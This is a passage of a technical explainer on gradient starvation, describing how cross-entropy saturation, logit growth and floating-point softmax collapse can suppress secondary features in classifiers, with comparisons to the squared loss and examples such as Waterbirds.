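# How the Loss Function and Confident Logits Suppress Secondary Features in Neural Networks

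## What does it mean for one feature to suppress another, and where does the loss come in?

A neural network classifier learns from examples to predict a label, and it can use any property of the input, called a feature, that helps. In most real data, several features predict the same label, and networks often learn one of them well and the rest poorly, even when a neglected feature would have been a better guide. A common explanation involves the loss function, the number that training reduces. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, an example that the network already classifies correctly and confidently contributes almost nothing to further training. According to this explanation, once a strong feature makes the predictions confident, little training signal remains for the network to learn the weaker features.

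The standard test case is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by combining pictures of birds with new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. The bird always determines the label, and the background matches it in 95% of training images. A ResNet-50, a common image network, reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images but 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations. This lower figure is the worst-group accuracy, meaning accuracy on the group, defined by label and spurious attribute (here the background), where the model does worst.

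The gap has narrowed since 2019 but remains. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, trained the same architecture in the ordinary way and got 93.6% accuracy overall and 74.9% on the worst group. When they removed the 240 exceptional images from the training set, worst-group accuracy fell to 33.4%. They also tested Qwen3-VL, a large vision-language model, without training it on the dataset, and instructed it to ignore the background. It scored 86.5% overall and 70.6% on its worst group, though the background may not have caused all of those errors.

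In this example, the background is the dominant feature, meaning the predictive feature that the network learns fastest. The bird is a secondary feature, meaning another predictive feature that competes with the dominant one. Gradient starvation occurs when a network learns a secondary feature less well because a dominant feature has already reduced the loss.

### One formula for every loss

Let the label y be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The network's raw output score, before anything turns it into a probability, is the logit. With two classes a single logit is enough, and its sign gives the predicted label. The margin m is the label times the logit. It is positive when the prediction is correct, and larger when the prediction is more confident. (Elsewhere "margin" can mean the distance from a data point to the decision boundary.)

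The simplest classifier is linear: its logit is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where each x is the value of a feature and each w is a weight that training adjusts. One feature might measure how much water the background contains, another how webbed the feet are. The training loss L is the average of some function ℓ(m) over the n examples, and gradient descent moves each weight in the direction that lowers L. Raising wⱼ by a small amount changes the margin of example i by yᵢxᵢⱼ times that amount, so the chain rule gives

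−∂L/∂wⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ g(mᵢ) · yᵢ · xᵢⱼ, where g(m) = −ℓ′(m).

The factor g is the gradient weight, which measures how strongly one example pushes on the parameters. The labels and feature values come from the data, so the choice of loss affects the expression only through g. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) starts from the same expression, written as a sum instead of an average.

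The factor g varies by example but is the same for every feature within an example. If the water in the background has already produced a large margin on some image, the resulting small g applies to every feature in that image, including the webbed feet. This shared factor couples one feature's learning to another's.

This effect is absent at the start of training. When all weights are zero, every margin is 0 and every example has the same gradient weight, g(0). Suppose the bird feature takes the values +1 and −1 and always matches the label, while the background feature takes the values +3 and −3 and matches 95% of the time. The gradient on the bird weight then has size g(0), and the gradient on the background weight has size 3 × (0.95 − 0.05) × g(0) = 2.7 g(0). The less reliable feature's weight therefore grows 2.7 times as fast at first, whatever the loss. The loss determines what happens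 to the other features once the margins have grown, but not which feature dominates.

In a real network, the derivative of the logit with respect to parameter j replaces the feature value xᵢⱼ in the formula. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) uses this form for a two-layer network, with the sigmoid of the negative margin as the gradient weight. These derivatives usually change during training, so when an early imbalance alters the parameters, it also alters the features available later. In the kernel regime, which very wide networks approach, a network instead behaves as a linear model over features fixed at initialisation, so the linear formula applies directly. *Gradient Starvation* (2020), the main theoretical paper on the effect, carries out its mathematical analysis in this regime.

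### What happens to the gradient weight as confidence grows

The table gives g for five losses at four margins. The logistic loss is cross-entropy for two classes.

| Loss | ℓ(m) | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 5 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | e^(−m) | 1 | 0.37 | 0.0067 | 0.000045 |
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−m)) | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.0067 | 0.000045 |
| Squared, target 1 | ½(1 − m)² | 1 | 0 | −4 | −9 |
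| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | 1 | 0 (kink) | 0 | 0 |
| Polynomial-tailed | 1/(1 + m) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.028 | 0.0083 |

The trend along a row matters more than the absolute size of its entries, because doubling a loss doubles every entry in its row and has the same effect on gradient descent as doubling the learning rate.

The last row comes from a family of losses that Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) defined in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* for the related problem of giving rare training examples extra influence in networks that fit all their training data. When m is above a switching point β, the loss is 1/(m − (β − 1))^α. Below β, it can take any form that keeps the whole loss convex, differentiable and decreasing. The table uses α = 1 and β = 0.

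At a margin of 5, the logistic model gives the correct label a probability of 99.3%, and the gradient weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.0067. This near-zero gradient weight on a confidently correct example is called saturation. How soon it sets in depends on the loss tail, meaning how fast the loss falls towards zero as the margin grows. The polynomial weight is slightly smaller than the logistic one at a margin of 1, but about four times as large at a margin of 5 and about 180 times as large at a margin of 10. A heavier tail can therefore make a difference only if training produces margins large enough for the tails to diverge.

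Misclassified examples keep nearly their full weight in the gradient. At a margin of −5 the logistic weight is 0.99, so one waterbird that the model confidently classifies as a landbird has about as much weight as 150 images at a margin of +5. Waterbirds has only 19 ordinary images for each exception. If the background alone produced those margins, the exceptions would supply nearly nine tenths of the gradient on the bird feature, and saturation on the ordinary images could not by itself explain why a network neglects the bird. But the network that Sagawa and colleagues trained classified all 56 waterbirds on land correctly in training and still failed on many new ones. Once a network has fitted the exceptions, by whatever means, their gradient weights shrink too.

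Training data of this kind are separable, meaning that the model can classify every example correctly with a positive margin. On separable data, the gradients of the losses in the table go to zero in two different ways.

With a loss that keeps decreasing as the margin grows, such as the exponential, logistic or polynomial-tailed loss, each example's weight in the gradient shrinks but never becomes exactly zero. A secondary feature can therefore keep receiving updates indefinitely, but they soon become negligible. In a linear model, scaling up weights that separate the data raises every margin and lowers the loss, so no finite weights minimise it. Soudry and colleagues prove that under gradient descent with a small enough step, the weights grow without bound while the loss goes to zero. Their max-margin theorem gives the direction of this growth when the loss has an exponential tail. In *On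 the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) solved a simplified one-hidden-layer network exactly and found that under cross-entropy the logit grows only about as fast as the logarithm of training time.

The squared loss, by contrast, has a target margin of 1. Its gradient weight is zero there and negative beyond it, so the gradient from an image at a margin of 5 has a weight of −4 and pushes against every feature that helped to classify it. If the dominant feature alone could bring every example to a margin of exactly 1, the gradient on every other feature would be zero and training would be over. If the dominant feature leaves some examples short of the target and others past it, the remaining errors can still strengthen or weaken a secondary feature. The hinge loss also has a target, but its gradient is zero beyond that target rather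 than negative. In the network of Tachet des Combes and colleagues, the hinge-loss logit grows exponentially until it reaches 1, when learning on that example stops.

A loss can suppress a secondary feature without saturating. The squared loss, for example, has no tail where its gradient gradually fades, but it can still leave a secondary feature with no gradient.

### Learned later, used less, or absent

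"Suppression" can mean that a network learns the secondary feature later, that the trained network uses it less, or that the feature is missing from the network's internal representation. Papers on the subject tend to switch between these claims, though evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

Delay is the easiest to show. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) separates a spurious feature's contribution to the logit from that of the core feature, which defines the class, and finds that the spurious contribution converges much faster. Tachet des Combes and colleagues coined the term "gradient starvation", which originally also meant delay. They considered a class in which every example has one feature and only a tenth have a second, equally informative one. If training stops once the network is 99.99% confident on the common feature,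 then by their bound, it can be at most 72% confident on an example that has only the rare feature.

A delayed feature may be learned later, or it may stay suppressed for the whole training run. LaBonte and Muthukumar studied a label given by the exclusive-or of two input bits, with a third bit as a simple shortcut that usually agrees with the label. They prove that if the share of exceptions to the shortcut shrinks quickly enough as the input dimension grows, accuracy on those exceptions goes to zero, even after as much training as the network would need to learn the exclusive-or on its own. When the exceptions kept a fixed and large enough share, their simulated networks did learn the exclusive-or, but later, and kept the shortcut as well.

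Worst-group accuracy detects reduced use of a feature at the end of training. This is closer to the definition in *Gradient Starvation*, where one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. A network can use a feature too little and still have learned it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and measured 73.8% worst-group accuracy on the ordinary test images. On images with the background replaced by plain grey, the same network scored 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. They started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large general image collection, so the network may have learned some bird features before they had to compete with the background. To remedy the low worst-group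 accuracy, they retrained only the last layer on group-balanced data. In Roder and Schweighofer's 2026 experiments, this method raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 90.7%, which would hardly be possible if the earlier layers had lost the information about the bird.

Researchers test whether a feature is absent from a network by freezing the network and training a simple classifier to read the feature off its internal activations, a procedure called decoding. Kirichenko and colleagues applied it to images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder object in the bottom half. When the two halves always agreed in training, the network scored 0% on its worst group, but decoding still recovered the harder feature with high accuracy if it was another digit or an item of clothing. Decoding worked less well when the bottom half showed cars and trucks.

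The best evidence that a suppressed feature can be absent from a network, rather than merely unused, comes from an older paper, *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020). Hermann and Lampinen gave a five-layer network an easy feature that matched the label 80% of the time and a harder one that matched it 90% of the time. The network relied on the easy feature, and they could reliably decode the harder one only from networks that were using it. Non-linear decoders did little better. In image networks trained with colour and shape as perfectly redundant cues, shape was harder to decode from some layers than before training.

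Later work suggests that a feature can be partly suppressed, and that the degree of suppression does not depend on the loss alone. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports that a complex core feature was easier to decode from three-layer networks trained with Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size for each parameter, than from networks trained with plain stochastic gradient descent. A network can also learn a feature well but represent it only faintly. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report an easy and a hard feature through separate outputs. Accuracy on held-out data was perfect for both, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in the last hidden layer. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap without closing it.

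## How does a confident prediction cut off the gradient to a second feature?

In 2018, Tachet des Combes and colleagues analysed the simplest case, a class in which all examples share a common feature but only some have an equally informative rare one. They assumed that examples from different classes never activate the same hidden units, so they could study each class separately.

Let q be the share of the class's examples that contain the rare feature. Let w₁ and w₂ be the strengths with which a hidden unit responds to the common and the rare feature, and let v be the weight that connects this unit to the logit. An example with only the common feature then has the margin v·w₁, and an example with both has the margin v(w₁ + w₂). Under cross-entropy, gradient descent with very small steps gives

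dw₁/dt = q · v · g(v(w₁ + w₂)) + (1 − q) · v · g(v·w₁)

dw₂/dt = q · v · g(v(w₁ + w₂))

where g(m) = 1/(1 + e^m) is the gradient weight of the logistic loss. Every example strengthens the common feature, but only the share q strengthens the rare one. Those examples also have the larger margin, because they contain both features, and therefore the smaller gradient weight. The response to the rare feature grows at most q times as fast as the response to the common one.

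At 99.99% confidence the common feature's logit is 9.2, and the rare feature's logit is at most q times as large, which gives the 72% bound for q = 1/10. The bound is 86% when one example in five has the rare feature, and 52% when one in a hundred does.

However, this bound does not depend on saturation. A loss whose gradient weight never changed would give w₂ = q·w₁ exactly, and hence the same 72%. The effect of saturation appears when we remove the common feature and train for the same length of time. In a linear model (v fixed at 1) that starts from zero with q = 1/10, the rare feature reaches only 66% confidence by the time the common feature reaches 99.99%. Without the common feature, the same amount of training brings the rare feature to 99.9%. The data contain enough examples to teach the rare feature, but the common feature has already made those examples easy, so they now contribute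 little gradient.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues also compared cross-entropy with the hinge loss, for a class with a single feature. With suitable starting weights, the logit u follows du/dt = 2‖x‖ · u · g(u), where ‖x‖ is the length of the input and g(u) is the size of the loss's derivative with respect to the logit. In the following figures, ‖x‖ is 1 and training time is the learning rate times the number of steps. Under the hinge loss, g equals 1 until the logit reaches its target of 1, so a logit that starts at 0.1 gets there in 1.2 units of time. Under cross-entropy, going from 0.1 to 1 takes 2.9 units, going from 1 to 5 takes another 20, and going from 5 to 10 takes more than 1,200.

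The hinge loss is much faster, but this does not help a rare feature. In the linear model with q = 1/10, the examples that contain both features reach a margin of 1 first, and their gradient is then zero. The rare feature's weight stops at q/(1 + q), about 0.09, while the common feature's weight continues to 1. The resulting ratio of 9% is only slightly better than the 7% cross-entropy reaches at 99.99% confidence, and further training with the hinge loss does not change it.

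Tachet des Combes and colleagues tested this experimentally with photographs of cats and dogs. They made every dog picture brighter and every cat picture darker, then trained a standard deep network. It classified all the altered test pictures correctly but only 43.2% of the original ones, which is worse than guessing. The network clearly relied on brightness. It is much less clear whether saturation was the reason, because brightness is also far easier to compute than the shape of an animal, and the experiment did not vary the loss.

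### Gradient weights that depend on each other

The 2018 analysis requires a person to name the features in advance, whereas *Gradient Starvation* derives them from the data and the network. It uses the kernel regime, where the logit of example i is φᵢ · θ. The vector θ contains the changes in the parameters since initialisation, and φᵢ contains the derivatives of the logit with respect to each parameter. These derivatives stay fixed during training.

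Multiply each φᵢ by its label yᵢ and stack the results as the rows of a matrix. The singular value decomposition splits this matrix into U S Vᵀ, with the following parts:

- Column j of V is a direction in parameter space. This direction is feature j.
- The singular value sⱼ is the strength of feature j.
- The entry Uᵢⱼ is the amount of feature j in example i.

The network's response to feature j is zⱼ = Σᵢ Uᵢⱼ mᵢ, a weighted sum of the margins. It also equals sⱼ times the component of θ along feature j.

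Such features need not match anything a person would name. In the linear example with a bird feature of ±1 and a background feature of ±3, the stronger singular direction is 0.96 × background + 0.29 × bird, and the weaker one is 0.96 × bird − 0.29 × background. A theorem about singular directions therefore applies to these mixtures.

In this notation, feature i starves feature j if

dzⱼ*/d(sᵢ²) < 0

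The asterisk marks the value at the optimum. On separable data, cross-entropy alone has no finite optimum, so the analysis adds weight decay, a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² on the size of the parameters. At the optimum the gradient of the total is zero, which means that

θ* = (1/λ) Σᵢ gᵢ yᵢ φᵢ

The trained parameters are a sum of the training examples, each multiplied by its gradient weight gᵢ, so an example that ends with a tiny gradient weight contributes almost nothing to them.

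This makes it possible to solve for the gradient weights instead of the parameters. The logistic loss at margin m equals the largest value of H(g) − g·m over all g between 0 and 1, where H(g) = −g log g − (1 − g) log(1 − g) is the entropy of a coin with bias g. The g that attains this maximum is exactly the gradient weight at m. Substituting the formula for θ* leaves a maximisation over the gradient weights alone (the "dual" problem), and gradient ascent on it with learning rate η gives

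dgᵢ/dt = η [ log((1 − gᵢ)/gᵢ) − (1/λ) Σₖ Kᵢₖ gₖ ]

The first term in the brackets is the margin at which an example would have the gradient weight gᵢ. The second is the margin that example i would get from the current gradient weights of all the examples. If the second is larger, gᵢ falls. Each entry of the matrix K = U S² Uᵀ measures how similar two examples are in the kernel, and is positive when learning one raises the margin of the other. The off-diagonal entries couple the examples, so progress on one can remove the gradient weight of another. Real training reaches the same end point as this equation but does not follow it step by step.

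At that end point, the response to feature j is

zⱼ* = (sⱼ²/λ) Σᵢ Uᵢⱼ gᵢ

Strengthening feature 1 leaves s₂ as it was, so it can change the response to feature 2 only through the gradient weights.

The paper's Theorem 2 proves that a stronger feature suppresses a weaker one in a case with two features and two examples (or two blocks of examples). Example 1 consists almost entirely of feature 1, with a small amount −δ of feature 2. Example 2 consists almost entirely of feature 2, with a small amount δ of feature 1. If δ is positive and feature 1 is the stronger, then dz₂*/d(s₁²) is negative, meaning that the learned response to feature 2 falls as feature 1 gets stronger. Example 2 provides most of the gradient for feature 2, but it also contains a little of feature 1. Strengthening feature 1 therefore raises example 2's margin and lowers that example's gradient weight.

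The derivative in the proof is proportional to −δ, so if δ were negative, the strong feature would help the weak one. Learning feature 1 would then make example 2 harder, which would increase that example's gradient weight.

A numerical example in the appendix has much stronger coupling, with entries of size 0.8 and 0.6 in U. The strength of feature 2 stays at 2 while that of feature 1 rises from 2 to 6, and the response to feature 2 falls throughout. The size of the drop depends on the weight decay. Solving the equations for λ = 0.01 shows the response to feature 2 falling by about a third, from 0.90 to 0.62, while the response to feature 1 rises from 6.3 to 9.0.

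The proof assumes the kernel regime, two features, weak coupling, some weight decay, and gradient weights small enough to replace log(1 − g) by −g. It applies only at the optimum, where the remaining gradient from the examples exactly balances the weight decay. The theorem therefore describes how a trained network divides its response between features. It does not describe how the gradient fades during training, as the equations of Tachet des Combes and colleagues do.

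### Two moons

The main illustration in *Gradient Starvation* (2020) uses two classes of points in the plane that form interlocking crescents, known as "two moons". A two-layer network with 500 hidden units, trained with cross-entropy, learned to separate them. In one arrangement, no straight line separates the crescents, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both axes. In the other, a slight shift opened a gap of 0.1, so a straight line can separate them. The network then reached nearly zero training loss with an almost straight boundary that ran very close to the points and used only the horizontal axis.

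Penalising the size of the logits recovered the curved boundary. Training longer did not, and neither did adding weight decay, dropout (which switches off random units during training) or batch normalisation (which rescales the activations inside the network). Switching from gradient descent to Adam, changing the architecture and changing the coordinate system also failed.

The comparison between the two arrangements fits the saturation account well, because the network learned the vertical axis when the horizontal axis left some points misclassified with a large gradient weight. But a network biased toward the straightest boundary that fits the data would behave the same way, and the experiment did not compare losses with different tails. Adam's failure also complicates the account, because Adam enlarges its steps when gradients become small and should have helped at least a little if small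 gradients were the whole problem.

*Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma (2026)* measured the gradients directly in graph networks that combine several modalities, meaning kinds of input such as images. When all modalities shared one loss, the dominant modality quickly reduced it, and the gradient that reached the weaker modality faded early. When each modality also had its own loss, both gradients stayed substantial. Starvation predicts this pattern, but an extra loss adds gradient by construction, so the larger gradients alone do not show that the weaker modality had been missing something useful.

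Some recent papers use "gradient starvation" in a wider sense that does not involve confident predictions. *Syntax vs. Semantics (2026)* uses it to mean slow training along directions in which the loss curves only slightly. The paper approximates the loss with a quadratic function, which has no flat tail and so cannot saturate. Evidence of starvation in this sense therefore does not show that confident predictions cause it.

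### An objection to the theorem

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) object in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that the theory does not cover even a simple linear task. Each input in their task has 300 coordinates. One is a shortcut, either +10 or −10, whose sign agrees with the label in 90% of the training examples. Another is the label itself, as +1 or −1, and the remaining 298 are random noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples with cross-entropy learned to depend on the shortcut, and did worse than chance on test data in which the shortcut usually disagreed with the label.

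Theorem 2 builds on Lemma 1, which assumes that U is almost an identity matrix. Under this assumption, each feature belongs to essentially one example, and different examples are nearly perpendicular in the kernel. Examples in the linear task are not nearly perpendicular. Two examples with the same label and shortcut value have an inner product made up of 100 from the shortcut, 1 from the label, and a noise term that is positive about half the time. The squared length of an example is only about 400, so this overlap is substantial.

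Spectral decoupling, the logit penalty that *Gradient Starvation* derives from its theory, still raises test accuracy on this task to 100%. Puli and colleagues conclude that the theory cannot explain why the penalty works here, and they propose an explanation based on uniform margins instead.

The objection applies to many other tasks too. An image background is a dominant feature because thousands of examples share it, and Lemma 1 excludes that kind of sharing. The theorem therefore proves that starvation can occur, but not that it occurs in Waterbirds or similar datasets.

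However, the objection does not refute the mechanism. The coupled equation for the gradient weights holds for any U, and only the sign of the effect depends on Lemma 1. In the linear task, the shortcut still raises the margins of 90% of the examples and lowers their gradient weights. But there is no proof that this explains the final solution, and Puli and colleagues have a competing theorem that does not involve starvation.

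### Whether longer training helps

With weight decay, starvation in the sense of Theorem 2 is permanent. Training has a finite optimum at which the response to the weaker feature is reduced, and once training reaches it, further steps do not change that response.

Without weight decay, the gradient shrinks but never reaches zero. For a single example with one feature of size 1 under the exponential loss, the margin follows dm/dt = e^(−m), so m = log(1 + t) and the gradient weight is 1/(1 + t). After a million units of training time, the margin is only 13.8 and the gradient weight is one millionth. The total of these weights over training still grows without limit, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper bound.

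Soudry and colleagues prove the general version for linear models on separable data. Under gradient descent with an exponential-tailed loss, the weights follow

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the max-margin solution, the smallest-norm weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets, and in exceptional cases it grows at most like log log t. The loss falls in proportion to 1/t.

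The class with a common and a rare feature is one of the exceptional cases. Setting w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0 gives every example a margin of 1. Examples without the rare feature require w₁ to be at least 1, so a nonzero w₂ would only increase the norm. The max-margin solution therefore gives the rare feature zero weight. All the log t growth goes to the common feature's weight, and the rare feature's weight can grow only within the remainder term.

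For the exponential loss, with v = 1 and both weights starting at zero, the two growth equations combine into

w₁ = w₂ + ((1 − q)/q) · (e^(w₂) − 1)

Once w₂ is large, it grows only like the logarithm of w₁, which grows like the logarithm of time. With q = 1/10, a confidence of 90% on the rare feature alone requires w₂ = 2.2, and by then w₁ is about 74. Plain gradient descent needs more than 10³² units of training time to get there, compared with about 80 without the common feature, so starvation in this example would eventually end but would outlast any real training run.

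### When the gradient rounds to zero

These results assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. A network with more than one output turns its logits into probabilities with the softmax, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. The usual implementation first subtracts the largest logit from every logit. For a correctly classified example, the correct class then contributes exactly 1 to the sum, and each other class contributes e^(−gap), where the gap is how far its logit is below the correct one.

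A 32-bit floating-point number keeps 24 significant binary digits, so adding anything much smaller than one ten-millionth to 1 gives 1 again. When the correct logit is far enough above the others, the softmax denominator, scaled so that the correct class contributes 1, rounds to exactly 1. The computed probability of the correct class is then also 1, and the gradient with respect to its logit is exactly zero. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) call this "softmax collapse" in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*.

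Van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog (2026), in *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking*, distinguish two forms of it. In absorption, the small terms disappear when the computer adds them to 1. The correct logit then gets no gradient, but the other logits still get a gradient of e^(−gap), so the example keeps a slight influence. In underflow, the gap is so large that e^(−gap) itself rounds to zero. If this happens for every incorrect class, the example has no influence at all. The approximate gaps follow from the number formats:

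| Number format | Gap for absorption (two classes) | Gap for underflow |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (half precision) | 7 | 17 |
| 32-bit | 16 | 104 |
| 64-bit | 36 | 745 |

Prieto and colleagues studied grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and only much later does well on new data. They trained a network with two hidden layers to add numbers modulo 113, without weight decay, and counted the collapsed examples at every pass through the data. Test accuracy stopped improving when the collapse began. The collapse began earlier with 32-bit than with 64-bit arithmetic in the softmax, and earlier still with 16-bit. When the training set was small, it began before test accuracy had improved at all.

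Two interventions support the view that the vanishing gradient stops the network from generalising. Setting the gradient of the correct class to zero stopped generalisation in much the same way. Replacing the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows linearly for positive logits and shrinks more slowly for negative ones let the network generalise without weight decay on the same small training set.

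Changing only the numerical precision altered the outcome, which is unusually direct evidence that a lost gradient can stop a network from learning something it is able to learn. The evidence about competing features is less direct. In these tasks, memorized training examples correspond to the dominant feature and the rule for addition corresponds to the secondary one, but nothing corresponds to a background that misleads the network on new images.

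In the same experiments, after the network had classified all its training examples correctly but before the gradient vanished, its updates turned towards the direction of its existing weights. In the output layer, the cosine similarity between the two directions reached 0.9, where 1 means identical. Moving in that direction multiplies all the logits by a common factor, which lowers the loss without changing any prediction. Most of the remaining gradient therefore made the network more confident in what it had already learned. When an optimiser removed this part of the gradient, the network generalised without the usual delay.

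How often networks reach these limits depends on how fast their logits grow. Under the logarithmic law, a margin of 16 takes about nine million units of training time and a margin of 36 takes about 4 × 10¹⁵. Some networks reach the limits much sooner. Van den Beemt and colleagues trained a four-layer network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for a million steps, and found many collapsed examples with 32-bit arithmetic. Most of the collapse disappeared with 64-bit arithmetic, although the number of absorbed examples still rose steadily.

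64-bit arithmetic only delayed the collapse in a ResNet18, a deeper image network, trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. The logits passed the limits of both formats within a million steps. Van den Beemt and colleagues attribute this to the network's skip connections, which add each block's input to its output and make the logits grow with depth. They had left out batch normalisation, which normally limits this growth. Adam can also speed up the growth because it divides each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes. This cancels much of the effect of shrinking gradients until they are nearly as small as a fixed constant, usually 10⁻⁸.

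For the class with a common and a rare feature, the model reaches these limits early in learning the rare one. In the linear example with q = 1/10, examples that contain both features reach the 32-bit absorption limit when the model is about 72% confident given the rare feature alone, and the 64-bit limit when it is about 82% confident.

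## Does the squared loss also suppress secondary features?

Under cross-entropy, starvation comes from a gradient weight that fades as the margin grows. The squared loss's gradient weight, 1 − m, instead decreases linearly and crosses zero at the target margin of 1. If networks trained with the squared loss neglect secondary features just as much, saturation cannot fully explain the neglect.

Whether the squared loss suppresses secondary features depends on what counts as a feature. In the kernel regime, learning one singular direction under the squared loss never suppresses the learning of another. But the network can still give little or no weight to a feature that a person would name, such as the bird in Waterbirds.

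### Modes that train independently

Take the singular value decomposition from the previous section, where feature j has strength sⱼ and the network's response to it is zⱼ. With the squared loss summed over the examples and a learning rate of 1, gradient descent with very small steps gives

dzⱼ/dt = sⱼ² (cⱼ − zⱼ), where cⱼ = Σᵢ Uᵢⱼ

The constant cⱼ is the response that the network would have if every margin were exactly 1. Starting from zero, the solution is

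zⱼ(t) = cⱼ (1 − e^(−sⱼ² t))

This equation has no term for any other feature. Each singular direction is a separate "mode" that approaches its own target at its own rate, and every mode with nonzero strength eventually reaches it. The modes are independent because the gradient weight is a straight-line function of the margin, so the contributions of different features to it add up. With cross-entropy, the gradient weight is a curved function of the margin, so the effect of one feature depends on how much margin the others have already supplied. *Gradient Starvation* makes the same contrast when it explains why earlier results for the squared loss do not carry over to cross-entropy.

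Weight decay does not couple the modes either. With a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖², the final response is cⱼ sⱼ²/(sⱼ² + λ), which does not depend on the strength of any other feature. In the previous section's numerical example, strengthening feature 1 cut the cross-entropy response to feature 2 by about a third. Under the squared loss, with the same data and weight decay, that response stays at 0.20 as feature 1 gets stronger. The squared loss therefore causes no starvation as defined in terms of singular directions.

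The squared loss does delay weaker modes, and the delay can be long. A mode one tenth as strong takes a hundred times longer to learn. When the stronger mode has covered 99% of the distance to its target, the weaker one has covered 4.5%, so if training stops there, the network has effectively not learned the weaker mode.

The linear example with a bird feature of ±1 and a background feature of ±3 shows such a delay. The strong mode, which is mostly background, learns 56 times as fast as the weak one. It finishes after about 0.5 units of training time, when the weights are about 0.09 on the bird and 0.28 on the background, and the exceptional images have a margin of −0.75. The weak mode then slowly moves weight from the background to the bird, and the model classifies the exceptional images correctly after 3.2 units. If training continues for long enough, the weights converge to exactly 1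 on the bird and 0 on the background, so the squared loss removes the shortcut completely in this example.

### Two cues that always occur together

The result in that example depends entirely on the exceptions, because they are the only images for which predicting from the background gives the wrong answer.

Suppose that every example contains two cues, of sizes a and b, that both agree with the label. The margin is then a·w₁ + b·w₂ on every example. The gradients on the two weights are g(m)·a and g(m)·b, so a linear model that starts at zero keeps its weights in the ratio a to b throughout training. This is true of every loss, because the loss affects only the shared factor g(m). Each cue contributes its size times its weight to the output, so the second cue always supplies b²/(a² + b²) of the output.

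The squared loss stops when the total margin is 1. With b = 1, the trained model looks like this:

| Size of first cue | Share of output from second cue | Margin if the first cue is missing | Margin if the first cue is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 10% | 0.1 | −0.8 |

Alone, the second cue would supply the whole margin of 1. When a first cue three times as large is also present, the second cue supplies only 0.1. The model still classifies correctly when the first cue is missing, but it misclassifies every example where the two cues conflict.

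The definition based on singular directions does not capture any of this. Every example, multiplied by its label, is the same vector (a, b), so the data have only one singular direction with nonzero strength, and it combines both cues. Making the first cue larger strengthens that direction and tilts it towards the first cue, but the response to it stays exactly on target. The only other direction has zero strength, so it has no response that could shrink.

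Cross-entropy gives the same split in this example. The total margin keeps growing, so the second cue's contribution grows too, but the first cue's remains nine times as large when a = 3. More training or a heavier loss tail doesn't change this ratio.

Suppression is stronger in the class where every example has a common feature and a tenth also have a rare one. Under the squared loss, only a weight of 1 on the common feature and 0 on the rare one gives every example the target margin of 1. Gradient descent first raises the rare feature's weight, which reaches 0.08 after 2.6 units of training time. The examples with both features then overshoot the target, so their gradient weight becomes negative and the rare feature's weight falls, reaching 0.001 by 50 units. Without the common feature, the same training would have brought it to 0.99.

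The squared loss thus unlearns the rare feature, which cross-entropy never does in this example.

### When the examples in a cluster differ

These examples have no noise, so a linear model can hit the target margin exactly. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) analyses a case where it cannot. The NTK, or neural tangent kernel, is the kernel that describes a network in the kernel regime. The data come from a mixture of Gaussian clusters, where cluster k contains a share πₖ of the data and has centre μₖ and variance σₖ² in every direction. Most of the data lie in clusters where the dominant feature agrees with the label, and a small remainder lie in clusters where it does not. The model is a linear network, and the number of examples is large enough to treat the data as continuous.

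Proposition 3.1 gives the learning speeds. The features are the eigenfunctions of the kernel, which play the role of singular directions for continuous data, and each eigenvalue is the rate at which its feature learns. Write σ̄² for the average variance Σᵢ πᵢσᵢ². If the cluster centres are perpendicular to one another, the direction of cluster k has the eigenvalue

λₖ = σ̄² + πₖ‖μₖ‖²

Because of the second term, the direction of a larger cluster is learned faster when the centres are equally far from the origin. Directions perpendicular to all the centres have only the first term. If the centres are not perpendicular to each other, the second term becomes an eigenvalue of the matrix Σₖ πₖμₖμₖᵀ.

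Proposition 3.2 describes the network after squared-loss training has finished. It assumes that the labels nearly separate the clusters. With perpendicular centres, the weight on the direction of cluster k is, up to the sign of its label,

wₖ = πₖ‖μₖ‖ / (σ̄² + πₖ‖μₖ‖²)

Suppose one cluster has 95% of the data and another has 5%, both with centres at distance 1. If the clusters have no spread, both directions get a weight of 1 despite the imbalance. With an average variance of 0.01, the weights are 0.99 for the larger cluster and 0.83 for the smaller. With an average variance of 0.1, they are 0.90 and 0.33, and the model also learns the larger cluster's direction seven times as fast.

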